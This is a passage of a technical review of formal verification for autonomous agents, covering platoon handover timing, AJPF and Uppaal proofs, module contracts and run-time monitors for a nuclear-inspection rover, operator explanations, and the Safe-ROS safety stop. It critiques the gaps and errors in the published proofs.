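People often need longer than the first three rows allow. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over from automation, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. For lorries, *Truck Tech Experts Reveal Safety Impact of Platoon Following Distance* reports that the risk of a rear-end crash rises considerably at gaps under one second if a person has to respond, but that automated responses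 leave very little risk even at half a second.

Hager, Sabry and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning*, tested what happens when a driver gets control back immediately. Fifty people in a moving simulator followed 10 metres behind another vehicle at 80 kilometres per hour. The simulator disconnected the platoon at the moment the front vehicle braked. Between 18 and 45 per cent of trials ended in a collision, depending on how hard the front vehicle braked and whether the driver had a display of the distance and the platoon's status, though the display did not significantly change the collision rate. The handover came at the worst possible moment and no group received a delayed one, so the experiment shows the danger of an immediate handover better than the benefit of waiting.

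An automated following system from the Dutch research organisation TNO uses the same kind of delay. In *Transition of Control*, Willemsen, Stuiver and Hogema explain that the driver can't act as a backup at the system's intended gap of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. If the driver presses the off button or touches the brake pedal, the system spends 10 or 15 seconds widening the gap before it returns control. In their simulator, drivers seemed to react more slowly to a braking vehicle just after automated driving than when driving manually. The experiment had only 16 participants, the automated run always came last, and the researchers excluded two drivers who never braked. Still, the result suggests that a gap designed for an alert driver may be too short for someone who has just taken over.

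Kamali and colleagues do not give the maximum spacing in metres. Their proof would hold whether it were 20 metres or 60, so an engineer has to choose a distance that suits human reactions. Besides a wide gap, the driver needs to know that she has control, and a person or system should check that she has taken the wheel. Kamali and colleagues mention a warning device and a control for taking the vehicle back, but leave communication with the driver out of the model.

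### When the leader does not answer

The property that AJPF verified for leaving is

□( G leave platoon ∧ ¬B leave agreement ) → □¬A speed to manual

In words, if the agent wants to leave throughout a run and never believes that it has the leader's agreement, it never switches the speed control to manual. The formula doesn't mention the steering, and it covers the gap only indirectly. In the verified version, the leader sends its agreement only after the vehicle reports that it has increased the gap, so a false report would lead to an early handover.

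The property can also prevent a driver from taking back control. If the leader's radio fails just after the driver asks to leave, her agent never receives the agreement and, as AJPF has proved, keeps the speed control on automatic for as long as she waits. None of the published properties guarantees that a driver who asks to leave will eventually get control.

The emergency exception should cover this case, but it appears in the written requirement and not in the formula. Kamali and colleagues do not define an emergency or specify who declares one. The right response would depend on the cause. After a radio failure, the vehicle could open the gap using its own sensors and then hand over. If the driver has seen a child run into the road, the vehicle should brake at once, and keeping the automatic controls on while it brakes may be safer. If a sensor has failed, keeping them on may be dangerous.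 A single exception for "emergencies" would leave the programmer to choose among these responses.

The platoon agent was meant to have two procedures for radio delays, one to keep the platoon safe during a short delay and another to dissolve it after a long one. Adding them increased the number of states so much that AJPF could not verify any property. The verified code therefore omits both, and the guarantees for joining and leaving apply only while communication is reliable.

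### Splitting the proof

Kamali and colleagues could not check the whole platoon with AJPF for two reasons. AJPF has no clocks, so it can't check whether a manoeuvre finishes within 90 seconds. It is also at least ten times slower than Java PathFinder, the checker it is built on, which is already slow. They could have checked a simplified model of the agents instead, but they wanted a proof about the program that runs in each vehicle. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that a slow check does not slow the agent, because the check takes place before the vehicle goes on the road.

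They therefore split the proof. AJPF checks one agent's code, using an untimed stand-in for the vehicle and the radio. A second model checker, Uppaal, then checks the timing of the whole platoon, using a simple model in place of each agent's code.

Uppaal works on timed automata, which *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes as state machines with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition between states can reset a clock, and it can have a guard that depends on a clock's value. To model a lane change that takes 15 to 25 seconds, for example, the automaton resets a clock to zero when the manoeuvre begins and allows the transition to "lane changed" only while the clock is between 15 and 25. Uppaal examines every possible timing by treating ranges of clock values together.

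For two vehicles, let *A* be an agent's program, *V* the timed model of its vehicle and *C* the timed model of the radio link. A prime marks a simplified version, without timing for *V* and *C* and without beliefs and intentions for *A*. The symbol ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies". If φₐ is a property of the agents' decisions and φₜ a property of timing, the proof has three parts:

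- *V*₁′ ∥ *A*₁ ∥ *C*′ ⊨ φₐ
- *V*₂′ ∥ *A*₂ ∥ *C*′ ⊨ φₐ
- *V*₁ ∥ *A*₁′ ∥ *C* ∥ *A*₂′ ∥ *V*₂ ⊨ φₜ

Together these imply that the real combination, *V*₁ ∥ *A*₁ ∥ *C* ∥ *A*₂ ∥ *V*₂, satisfies both properties. The argument depends on four conditions.

The untimed models must allow every run that the timed models allow. Removing a deadline meets this requirement because it only adds possible runs. For example, "a reply arrives within 3 seconds" becomes "a reply eventually arrives", which includes replies after 2 seconds and after 2 hours. If the agent decides correctly in all of these runs, it also decides correctly in those that can actually occur.

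Each property must concern either decisions or timing. Kamali and colleagues allow the two kinds to be combined, as in "the manoeuvre finishes within 5 seconds, and the agent believes it has started". They exclude "the agent believes within 5 seconds that it has started", because neither checker could test that alone. Beliefs must also stay within one agent.

The required assumption that reasoning takes no time is a fair approximation for manoeuvres that last many seconds. It would be harder to defend for emergency braking, where a delay in noticing an event could use up much of the available gap.

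The simple agent model must behave like the program. In 2016 the researchers built the model by hand, extracted formulas describing its behaviour, and checked the agent's code against them. In 2017 they instead recorded the 1,396 states that AJPF found and used an algorithm to remove internal beliefs and merge equivalent states. Further reductions left 34 states, which they converted by hand into an automaton with 29 locations. A mistake in that conversion could still make the model behave differently from the program.

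The first condition failed in an early version. The stand-in vehicle always reported a successful lane change when the agent asked for one, although a real driver may fail to change lanes. AJPF therefore never explored a failed lane change and did not detect that the agent had no plans for it. Simulation exposed the problem, and Kamali and colleagues corrected both the stand-in and the agent.

### What each checker established

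AJPF verified that the agent never starts a lane change or automates the speed without the leader's agreement. The agent also never automates the speed if it never believes that the vehicle has changed lane, and never automates the steering if it never believes that the vehicle is close enough. AJPF also verified that if the leader always eventually agrees to a request and the vehicle is not yet in the right lane, the agent eventually starts the lane change.

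Most of these formulas cover only runs in which the agreement never arrives, but AJPF can still use them to detect an agent that changes lane just before the agreement arrives. The agent can't know at that moment whether the agreement will come, so it would also change lane in a run where it never does. AJPF will explore that run and find the violation if the stand-in can withhold the agreement forever. If the stand-in always grants the request, the formula's "if" part is never true, so the formula holds even if the agent changes lane too early.

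The checks took around 12 hours in the 2016 version and around 20 minutes in the 2017 version, in which Kamali and colleagues limited the stand-in to combinations of percepts and messages that a real vehicle could plausibly produce. They acknowledge that the checks therefore no longer show how the agent responds to completely unexpected input, such as contradictory messages from a faulty radio.

Uppaal took less than 3 seconds to check a platoon of one leader and three followers. It verified that a vehicle receives agreement to join only after the vehicle making room has reported a sufficient gap, and that the gap closes again once the new vehicle has joined. The check was fast partly because the leader handles one request at a time. Without this rule, one vehicle could leave while the next was making room for another to join, and the platoon might close the large combined gap while the new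 vehicle was moving into it.

The timing properties limit a completed joining manoeuvre to 50 to 90 seconds and a completed leaving manoeuvre to 30 to 50 seconds. These figures do not match the stated times of the individual steps, which are 20 ± 5 seconds for a lane change and 10 ± 5 seconds each for changing a gap and approaching the vehicle in front. Joining involves one lane change, one approach and two gap changes, since X opens the gap and later closes it. Leaving involves one gap change and one lane change.

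| Manoeuvre | Total if a gap change takes 10 ± 5 seconds, as printed | Total if it takes 20 ± 5 seconds | Verified limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | 30–70 seconds | 50–90 seconds | 50–90 seconds |
| Leaving | 20–40 seconds | 30–50 seconds | 30–50 seconds |

The second column of totals fits exactly, so the printed time for a gap change is probably a mistake. The driver must wait for the gap to open before she gets the controls. That wait is 5 to 15 seconds using the printed figure and 15 to 25 using the corrected one. She spends the rest of the time changing lanes herself.

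That lane change is the least predictable step. If the leader receives no report of success in time, it orders X to close the gap and prepares for the next request. A real driver may hesitate and then start to move in just as X closes up. X's distance controller would then have to prevent a collision. Kamali and colleagues leave the verification of that controller to other methods.

### Checking that the next lane is free

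In the 2016 and 2017 versions, Kamali and colleagues assumed that lane changes were safe. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a controller that checks for space using two kinds of area on the road, reservations and claims. A vehicle's reservation is the area it occupies plus the distance it needs to stop. Its claim works like a turn signal, marking an area it may move into.

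1. When the agent asks for a lane change, the controller places a claim in the next lane.
2. If the claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation, the controller waits for a limited time. If the overlap remains, it withdraws the claim and reports failure to the agent.
3. If the space is free, the controller turns the claim into a reservation, so the vehicle holds space in both lanes while it moves across.
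4. When the vehicle has changed lane, the controller releases the space in the old one.

Kamali and colleagues used Uppaal to verify, for four vehicles and a leader, that the new system cannot get stuck, that vehicles can still join and leave, and that the earlier time limits still hold. They did not run AJPF again, because the new controller exchanges the same messages with the agent as before. This spares a developer who wants to replace one module considerable work. However, they describe the agent's code as unchanged in one place and as reused "with only minor changes" in another. Even a small change to the plan rules would require a new check.

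They reuse a proof, written in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, that no two reservations ever overlap. The proof assumes that all vehicles keep their distance from those in front and behind, and that they follow the protocol for changing lanes around the platoon. An ordinary driver who cuts in without checking for a claim would break the second assumption.

Driving in a platoon seems to break the first requirement, that reservations stay separate. At 80 kilometres per hour, a vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 41 metres to stop, so with gaps of 5 metres its reservation would extend well past the vehicle in front. Under the published definition, the reservations would stay separate only below about 28 kilometres per hour. At motorway speeds, the proof needs a different definition that accounts for the stopping distance of the vehicle in front.

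## An inspection rover: guarantees between modules and answers for operators

The platoon researchers worked out how the proofs about the agent, timing and lane changes fitted together for one system. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose a more general method for robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), the common middleware through which software modules exchange messages. They write down what each module needs from the others and what it delivers in return, check that these statements fit together, and verify each module by whatever method suits it.

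The example is a Jackal, a small wheeled rover, in a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover has to take radiation readings at 12 waypoints and then return to the door, which is waypoint 0 and the decontamination zone. If the radiation at a waypoint is too high, the rover must abandon the mission and go back to the door. The simulation does not model the battery.

### Four modules and the agent's rules

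The rover's ROS program contains many small modules, most of them from well-tested libraries. Luckcuck and colleagues merge them into three and add the agent, which runs outside ROS.

- Localisation estimates the rover's position from its sensors.
- Navigation plans a path, drives the rover and reports the result.
- The radiation module sorts each reading into green (below 120), orange (from 120 up to 250) or red (250 and above).
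- The agent, written in GWENDOLEN, decides whether to move or to take a reading.

The main plan rules are short enough to give in words.

| Triggering event | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| New goal: inspect a waypoint | No belief in orange or red danger; not going to the door | Record "going to" that waypoint; drive there |
| Navigation reports a successful move | Going to a waypoint that has a successor | Delete the "going to" record; take a reading; record the waypoint as inspected; adopt the goal of inspecting the next one |
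| Navigation reports a successful move | Going to the door | Log "decontamination"; do nothing more |
| Navigation reports a failed move | Going to any waypoint | Log the failure |
| Agent comes to believe in red danger (a similar rule covers orange) | Not already going to the door | Record "going to the door"; drive there |

These rules depend on when the radiation module sends its reports, though a programmer couldn't tell this from the rules alone. Suppose the danger percept arrives while the rover is still driving to waypoint 7. The agent records "going to the door" and sends the rover there, but it keeps the old record, "going to 7". When the rover reaches the door, the rule for a successful move to a waypoint applies first, so the agent takes a reading at the door and records waypoint 7 as inspected. This can't happen if the radiation module reports only when the agent orders a reading,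 because by then the agent has deleted the old record. Luckcuck and colleagues publish only part of the program, so another rule may also prevent it.

The published rules also contain no percept for an operator's order. If an operator used the navigation software to cancel a drive, and the software reported a failed move, the agent would log the failure and the rover would stand still. The rover would appear to have obeyed, but a later danger percept would set it moving again.

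### Chaining two contracts

A contract consists of an assumption *A* about a module's inputs *i* and a guarantee *G* about its outputs *o*. Its meaning is

*A*(*i*) → ◇*G*(*o*)

In words, if the module receives an input that satisfies its assumption, it eventually produces an output that satisfies its guarantee, but as before, there is no deadline.

| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
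| Localisation | None | It outputs exactly one position |
| Navigation | It receives exactly one position | It reports "at (*x*, *y*)" exactly when the agent has ordered a move to (*x*, *y*) and the position it received is (*x*, *y*) |
| Radiation module | The reading is zero or more | When the agent orders an inspection, it marks the waypoint as inspected and gives the reading the right colour |
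| Agent | The radiation status is green, orange or red | It orders the right move or inspection |

The contracts for localisation and navigation can be chained by hand.

1. Localisation assumes nothing, so it eventually outputs exactly one position.
2. That output is navigation's input.
3. Navigation assumes that it receives exactly one position, so its assumption holds.
4. Navigation therefore eventually delivers its guarantee.

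With *L* for localisation and *N* for navigation, the chain is

true → ◇*G_L*,  *G_L* → *A_N*,  *A_N* → ◇*G_N*,  and therefore  true → ◇*G_N*

The system property is that navigation's reports of arrival eventually agree with the estimated position. This does not guarantee that the rover reaches its destination. A rover with a jammed wheel satisfies the property because it never reports arrival, and a rover that does report arrival could be somewhere else if the estimate is wrong.

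Luckcuck and colleagues use a similar rule for a module that receives input from several others. They apply it to the agent, which receives reports from the navigation and radiation modules, and conclude that the agent's guarantee eventually holds if the rover has a single position and the radiation reading is not negative. The rule assumes that outputs persist, so that both reports are available together. Users of the method have to ensure this, and on a rover such persistence could be risky, because a green status from waypoint 6 might still be in force at waypoint 7.

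The conclusion is also only as good as the agent's guarantee, which has three parts:

- after a safe reading, it orders a move to the next waypoint, or to the door if there is none;
- at a waypoint it has not inspected, it orders an inspection;
- if the status is orange or red, or no waypoints remain, it orders a return to the door.

The last two conflict when the rover is at an uninspected waypoint and the status is red, because the agent can issue only one command at a time. The printed formula for the last part is also wrong, because it applies to every number *i* for which waypoint *i* + 1 does not exist, whether or not the rover is at waypoint *i*. There is no waypoint 13, so taken literally the formula requires the agent to order a return to the door at all times. Luckcuck and colleagues apply their rules by hand and hope to automate them. A program that tested whether all the guarantees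 can hold at once would find both faults.

### The evidence for each module

Chaining the contracts shows only that the modules would work together if each met its contract, so Luckcuck and colleagues had to check the modules separately.

| Module | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Code review | Its message format has room for only one position |
| Navigation | 47 simulated drives to random places | The rover stopped 21.4 cm from its goal on average; the best run was 8 cm away and the worst 43 cm |
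| Agent | Model checking with AJPF | The program satisfies properties based on all three parts of its guarantee |
| Radiation module | Proof by hand | A short model program gives each reading the right colour |

Only the proof for the agent covers the code that the rover runs, and the proof for the radiation module covers a model of that module. Testing localisation in the simulator would have shown little, because the simulated sensors have no noise. Luckcuck and colleagues accept that a regulator might want trials with a physical robot.

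The paper concludes that navigation meets its contract because the rover was set to stop within 25 cm of the goal in each direction. The average run fits that tolerance, but an error of 43 cm is too large even if it is split evenly between the two directions. The paper also gives the standard deviation as 4 mm, which can't be right, since the best and worst runs alone would make it at least 37 mm. The rover is therefore less consistent than the paper suggests, which matters if it has to keep its distance from waste drums.

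AJPF's results are belief properties, so they depend on which beliefs the engineers choose. AJPF's property language handles decimal coordinates poorly, so Luckcuck and colleagues use the agent's "going to" records instead. The property for red danger is

□( B danger_red → ◇ B going(0) )

The agent records "going to the door" just before it orders the drive. If a programmer deleted the drive command from that rule, the property would still hold even though the rover would stay in the radiation. Checking a property about the agent's actions would reveal the mistake.

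Luckcuck and colleagues found a similar weakness themselves. The command to take a reading doesn't name a waypoint, so an agent that skipped waypoint 4 could satisfy the property for waypoint 4 by taking a reading at waypoint 5. They added a second version of the property, which requires the agent to record each waypoint as inspected. Another of their properties is vacuous, because its "if" part requires the agent to believe both that it is going to the door and that it isn't.

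Contracts make it easier to replace a module, since a new one that meets the same contract leaves the chain intact. Luckcuck and colleagues demonstrate this with a second agent written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. They also reviewed 56 papers on verifying autonomous systems and judged that their approach would suit the systems in 20 of them. Most of the unsuitable systems were swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar parts.

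### When an assumption breaks

A run-time monitor checks the robot's behaviour against a formal property while the robot works. It covers only the current run, but it can catch faults that the design-time checks missed. Luckcuck and colleagues' tool, VANDA, turns each module's guarantees into a monitor, which runs as an extra ROS module and reads the messages that the other modules send. They had to make the agent publish some of its beliefs, such as which waypoint it is at, because the monitor could not otherwise observe them. Over 30 runs, monitoring added negligible time to the mission.

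When a monitor detects a violation, it publishes an error message, and the designer must decide how the robot responds. The monitor does not check assumptions. A failed radiation sensor could return a reading of −5.

1. The reading breaks the radiation module's assumption that readings are zero or more.
2. The model program tests only whether the reading is below 120, so it outputs green.
3. The agent receives a valid colour and sends the rover to the next waypoint.
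4. The monitor reports nothing, because the guarantee says nothing about negative readings.

Luckcuck and colleagues monitor only guarantees because one module's assumption is usually another module's guarantee, so checking both would duplicate work. They concede that assumptions about the environment need separate treatment. They also note that a violated guarantee doesn't show whether the module is faulty or received bad input.

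An earlier study did monitor an assumption of this kind. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) gave a simulation of NASA's Mars rover a GWENDOLEN agent that patrols three waypoints. The rover should skip a waypoint while radiation there is high, and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind. They used a different method for each part of the system.

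| Part | Tool | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | AJPF | If the agent orders a drive to waypoint A, it eventually believes it is there |
| Interface between agent and environment | Dafny | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages that start tasks and return results | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | Every task that a module requests eventually returns a result |
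| Readings during the mission | Run-time monitor | Wind speed and radiation are never negative |

The last property is an assumption of the Dafny model, and a reading of −5 would violate it. Cardoso and colleagues also rewrote the rover's controls so that a client module can cancel a task in progress, as a stop command requires. They left the results separate but planned to link them in a single framework, which the contracts later provided.

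A monitor can also intervene. In *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, Ferrando and Cardoso attach "safety shields" to individual plan rules. A shield checks every step before the agent carries it out, so it stays in force throughout the plan, unlike a guard. In their example, a rover can cross a nuclear plant through waypoint 2 or, more slowly, through waypoint 4. A shield requires low radiation on the fast route. If the rover detects high radiation at waypoint 2, the shield makes the plan fail, sends the rover back to waypoint 1 and has the agent try the other route.

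The rover has already entered the radiation by then, because it measures the level only on arrival. The developer also has to list an opposite for each action, and some actions have none. The added running time grows in proportion to the number of steps checked, and nested shields are the slowest. Shields suit hazards that the agent can avoid by taking another route, but not an operator's stop, which the agent must not treat as a failure.

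### Answers from the log

An operator who sees the rover turn back needs to know whether it has found radiation, met an obstacle or misread a sensor. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* describes how a BDI agent could help the operator find out. The paper, dated October 2022, presents a design and leaves its implementation to future work.

In this design, all the robot's information passes through the agent and a second program, the explainer. The explainer stores sensor data, the beliefs the agent derived from them, and the plan rules the agent used. In the paper's example, a rover driving from waypoint A to waypoint B comes to believe there is an obstacle ahead and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the explainer can trace the decision back through these records.

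1. It finds the command that sent the rover to C.
2. It finds the plan rule that issued the command, and the event that triggered the rule, which was the new belief about an obstacle.
3. It looks up the other beliefs that satisfied the rule's guard, and the sensor data behind them.
4. It adds the goal or restriction that the plan served, which was to avoid collisions.

The answer is that the sensors detected an obstacle between A and B, and that the rover must not hit obstacles. The explainer could attach a camera image so the operator can judge for herself. Access to the original data matters because the log records the agent's beliefs, which may be false. With the broken radiation sensor, the explainer would truthfully report that the agent moved on because the status was green, and only the raw reading of −5 would show the operator that something was wrong.

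"Why can't you go to waypoint X?" is harder to answer because the log contains nothing about a trip that never happened. The explainer has to give the agent the instruction as a dry run. The agent looks for a matching plan rule and tests its guard, and the explainer reports which condition failed. In the paper's example, X is closer to a waste drum than the rover may go.

A standard reasoning cycle would need changes to support a dry run. If a plan's guard passed, a GWENDOLEN agent would go straight on to the plan's first step, which might send the rover to the place the inspector was asking about. A dry run therefore has to stop before any action and leave the agent's real beliefs and intentions untouched. A nuclear inspector could use dry runs to test safety rules before the agent controls a robot. But each one covers a single instruction under one set of beliefs, so dry runs can't replace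 model checking.

### Which explanations people prefer

An explainer with access to everything could easily tell the operator too much. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) surveyed 33 volunteers from academic institutions online about what explanations they would want. Each volunteer read at least three of six short descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. In one, the user asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher without them because it can't open the door with its hands full. The volunteers rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations.

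Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If the analysis used the ratings as given, the fitted model implies that 42 per cent of people with the lowest surprise rating would want an explanation, as would 71 per cent of those with the next rating and 89 per cent of those with the middle one.

| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
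|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus a redundant further action | 4.06 |
| An extensive account of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive account of current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

For the inspection rover, this suggests that the operator would find it more useful to hear that the radiation at waypoint 7 is red than that the rover is returning to the door. *An Abstract Architecture* cites two earlier studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal. In one study, those explanations were also longer and more detailed, which may account for the preference. Wang and colleagues' volunteers had no robot in front of them and nothing at stake, so their ratings may not apply to an operator in a hurry.

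Wang and colleagues also built a prototype in Jason. It keeps a list of pairs of actions in which the user expects the second to follow the first, and it explains an action that doesn't complete a pair on the list. In their algorithm, the robot then adds the new pair to the list and does not explain it again. This avoids tedious repetition in a kitchen, but the inspection rover's operator might be told why the rover abandoned its mission the first time and not the second, even if the reason is different.

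### Calling for attention

Logs and dry runs help only an operator who thinks to ask. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) proposes agents that show their progress and alert people without being asked. It extends the CAN language so that each task has a visible status: pending, active, succeeded or failed. The original CAN removes a finished task without recording whether it succeeded.

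The agent also estimates its progress by dividing its position in the current plan by the plan's length. Suppose a task has two possible plans, one with two actions and one with three. The event and the choice of plan each count as a step, so the plans have lengths of four and five. After starting the first action of the shorter plan, the agent is at step three of four, or 75 per cent. If that action fails and the agent switches to the longer plan, it is at step two of five, and the estimate falls to 40 per cent. A sudden fall could warn an operator that something has gone wrong. But the measure ignores how long each step takes, so a long drive counts the same as sending a message.

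A programmer can make an agent call for attention by writing rules that create a new task whenever the agent holds certain beliefs. Archibald and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that lands because of a faulty engine. Its belief that it has parked triggers a task that sends its location to a human teammate. They checked the example's 44 states and verified that this belief always leads to the task. The teammate learns where to collect the drone, but too late to influence the landing. An operator who might want to intervene needs the alert when the engine fault appears. The inspection rover could use a similar rule for failed moves, which its agent only logs.

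Archibald and colleagues leave a survey of what people most need to see to future work. None of these studies shows that explanations help an operator override a robot at the right moment or for the right reason. Wang and colleagues measured preferences, and they cite a virtual search-and-rescue experiment in which well-timed explanations improved team performance and another study in which context and recent actions helped users understand a robot's failures. These results are encouraging, but a team can perform better on average and still fail to stop the robot the one time it should. A direct test would measure late, missed and unnecessary stops while operators supervise sound and faulty runs, with and without explanations. Some of the faults should be false beliefs held by the agent, because a clear explanation of a false belief might persuade an operator not to intervene. Operators also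 need a stop that works independently of the agent.

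## Safe-ROS: the agent as a separate safety stop

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) reverses the agent's usual role. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives an inspection robot through a nuclear waste store. A GWENDOLEN agent with a single plan rule takes no part in the mission but stops the robot when an obstacle is too close.

The agent serves as a Safety Instrumented Function. In chemical plants and the oil and gas industry, this is a function, separate from normal control, that detects a hazard and brings the plant to a safe state. For example, it might shut a feed valve when the pressure in a vessel passes a limit, whatever the control system is doing. Benjumea and colleagues argue that navigation software needs similar supervision because it works with estimates. The software infers the robot's position by matching laser scans to a map, and sensor noise or a wrong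 estimate can occasionally steer the robot towards a wall. They verify the safety function that should catch such errors, rather than the navigation software itself.

Their robot is an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled vehicle 61.5 cm long and 58 cm wide. AgileX Robotics' *SCOUT MINI User Manual* (2020) warns that the robot has no sensor for avoiding obstacles and makes whoever builds the complete system responsible for the risk assessment.

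### From a laser reading to a zero command

The requirement is that when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. A single stop goes through these stages.

1. A laser scanner measures the distance to everything around the robot, and a ROS module flattens the result into a two-dimensional scan.
2. A Java program outside ROS receives the scan over a network connection and finds the shortest distance in it.
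3. If that distance is below 0.05 metres, the program gives the agent the percept `too_close`.
4. The new belief triggers the agent's only rule, `+too_close: {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped`. The guard is always true.
5. The action `stop_moving` makes the Java program send the message "true" to ROS. The agent then adds the belief `stopped`.
6. A Python program, called the interceptor here, sits between navigation and the motors. It normally passes on every velocity command, but after a "true" message it sends a velocity of zero instead.

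The Java program compares the distance with 5 cm, so the agent never receives a distance. The printed code measures the 5 cm from the scanner, not from the robot's bodywork. If the scanner is in the middle of the robot, an obstacle touching the robot's side is still 29 cm from the scanner, so no outside object could produce a reading of 5 cm. The robot did stop in tests, so the scanner may be near an edge or other code may correct for the robot's size. AJPF could not have found such a mistake, because its check starts from the percept.

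### "Immediately" becomes "eventually"

To turn the requirement into logic, Benjumea and colleagues used the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which accepts a restricted form of English. An engineer fills in fields such as the condition, the component, the timing and the response, and the tool produces a formula. FRET can express deadlines, but AJPF can't check them, so Benjumea and colleagues used the tool's default timing, "eventually". The property they gave AJPF is

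□( B too_close → ◇ B stopped )

In words, whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it must eventually believe that it has stopped. AJPF verified this. The result is easy to check by hand, because the rule has no condition that could block it. The agent issues the stop command in one pass of its reasoning cycle and adds the belief in a later one.

However, a rule in its own program makes the agent conclude that it has stopped, without checking the wheels. The property would therefore still hold if the command `stop_moving` were deleted, as with the inspection rover's record of going to the door. The printed program also never removes the belief `stopped`, so after the first stop the property holds for every later obstacle, whatever the agent does.

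Another doubt is that the property may be vacuously true. In the printed excerpt, the test environment chooses at random whether to supply the percept `stopped` and supplies no others, so the agent would never believe `too_close`. The full code may supply `too_close` elsewhere, and the usual check for vacuous truth would show whether it does.

A stronger check would supply `too_close` at unpredictable moments and test for the action itself, with □( B too_close → ◇ A stop_moving ). The belief `stopped` could be based on the robot's actual speed, which the Scout Mini reports every 20 milliseconds. The agent would then have evidence that the robot had stopped, and could raise an alarm if the speed did not fall.

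### What Dafny proved about the interceptor

A stop command is useless if the interceptor ignores it, so Benjumea and colleagues verified the interceptor's logic in Dafny. In this language, a programmer writes each method with statements of what must be true before and after it runs. Dafny turns the method and these statements into logical formulas, and an automatic theorem prover tries to prove them for every possible input without testing each one. The interceptor's logic produced three of these formulas, which are called proof obligations.

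| Part of the interceptor | What Dafny proved |
|---|---|
| Start-up | No stop is in force |
| Arrival of a message from the agent | A stop is in force if the message is "true", and not if it is "false" |
| Arrival of a velocity command | If a stop is in force, the output is zero; otherwise it is the command, unchanged |

The proofs apply to a short model, which Benjumea and colleagues wrote by hand to match the Python program. The model represents a velocity as three whole numbers, but a ROS velocity command has six components, three for movement and three for turning. If the Python program set the forward speed to zero but left the turning speed unchanged, the robot could swing a corner into the obstacle, and this error would not show up in the model.

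In the model, the interceptor produces output only when a velocity command arrives. If the navigation software crashes just as the agent orders a stop, the interceptor has no command to replace, and the robot's own electronics have to end the motion. According to AgileX Robotics, they set the speed to zero after 500 milliseconds without a new command. At half a metre per second, the robot would travel 25 cm in that time. The interceptor could avoid this delay by sending a zero-velocity command as soon as it receives the agent's message, and the Python program may already do so.

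The paper's text and its Dafny model also differ on how a stop ends. According to the text, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive. In the model, a stop lasts until the interceptor receives the message "false", but the printed Java code sends only "true".

GWENDOLEN triggers the rule when the agent gains the belief `too_close`, so the agent sends only one message for as long as the belief persists. If the interceptor released the robot when no further message arrived, the robot would be free to drive while the obstacle was still in front of it. Under the model, the robot stays where it is until somebody sends "false" or restarts the interceptor.

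The second version is safer. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks*, an informal guide for engineers, advises that a protective trip should not reset itself without good justification. But the first proof obligation leaves a gap, because the interceptor starts with no stop in force. If it crashes during a stop and the computer restarts it, the stop is lost, and the agent won't resend the message because its belief has not changed. The interceptor should start in the stopped state and wait for a deliberate release.

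### Whether five centimetres is enough

A robot that reacts after a delay *t* and then brakes at a constant rate *b* from speed *v* needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*b*

At 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers 5 cm in 100 milliseconds, so the whole chain from scanner to motors must finish in less time than that and leave room to brake. Benjumea and colleagues give neither the robot's speed nor the delay. The table uses braking at 2 m/s² and a total delay of 200 milliseconds, perhaps made up of up to 100 waiting for the next scan, 50 for conversion, the network and the agent, and 50 waiting for the next velocity command. The top speed of 3 metres per second comes from the manual, but the other figures are invented.

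| Speed | Time to cover 5 cm | Braking distance alone | Distance needed with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 500 ms | 0.3 cm | 2.3 cm |
| 0.2 m/s | 250 ms | 1.0 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 0.3 m/s | 167 ms | 2.3 cm | 8.3 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 100 ms | 6.3 cm | 16.3 cm |
| 3.0 m/s | 17 ms | 225 cm | 285 cm |

Under these assumptions, a threshold of 5 cm is adequate up to about 0.2 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot would hit the obstacle even if the agent reacted instantly. If the robot could brake at 5 m/s², it would have to start braking within 50 milliseconds. *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*, a thread on a robot developers' forum, claims about that reaction time for a guard on velocity commands that runs 20 times a second, but the figure doesn't include the time needed to detect an obstacle.

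Braking harder can also be dangerous, and one reply in the same thread points out that an instant stop isn't safe for many robots. For example, a robot carrying something tall or heavy might tip over or drop it.

A designer would do better to limit the robot's speed in its motor electronics, where the navigation software can't change the setting, or to make the threshold grow with speed, using the formula above. With either change, an engineer could state the requirement as a distance and a deadline. Benjumea and colleagues suggest, as future work, checking deadlines with the method from the platoon study, which paired AJPF with a timed model.

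### The tests

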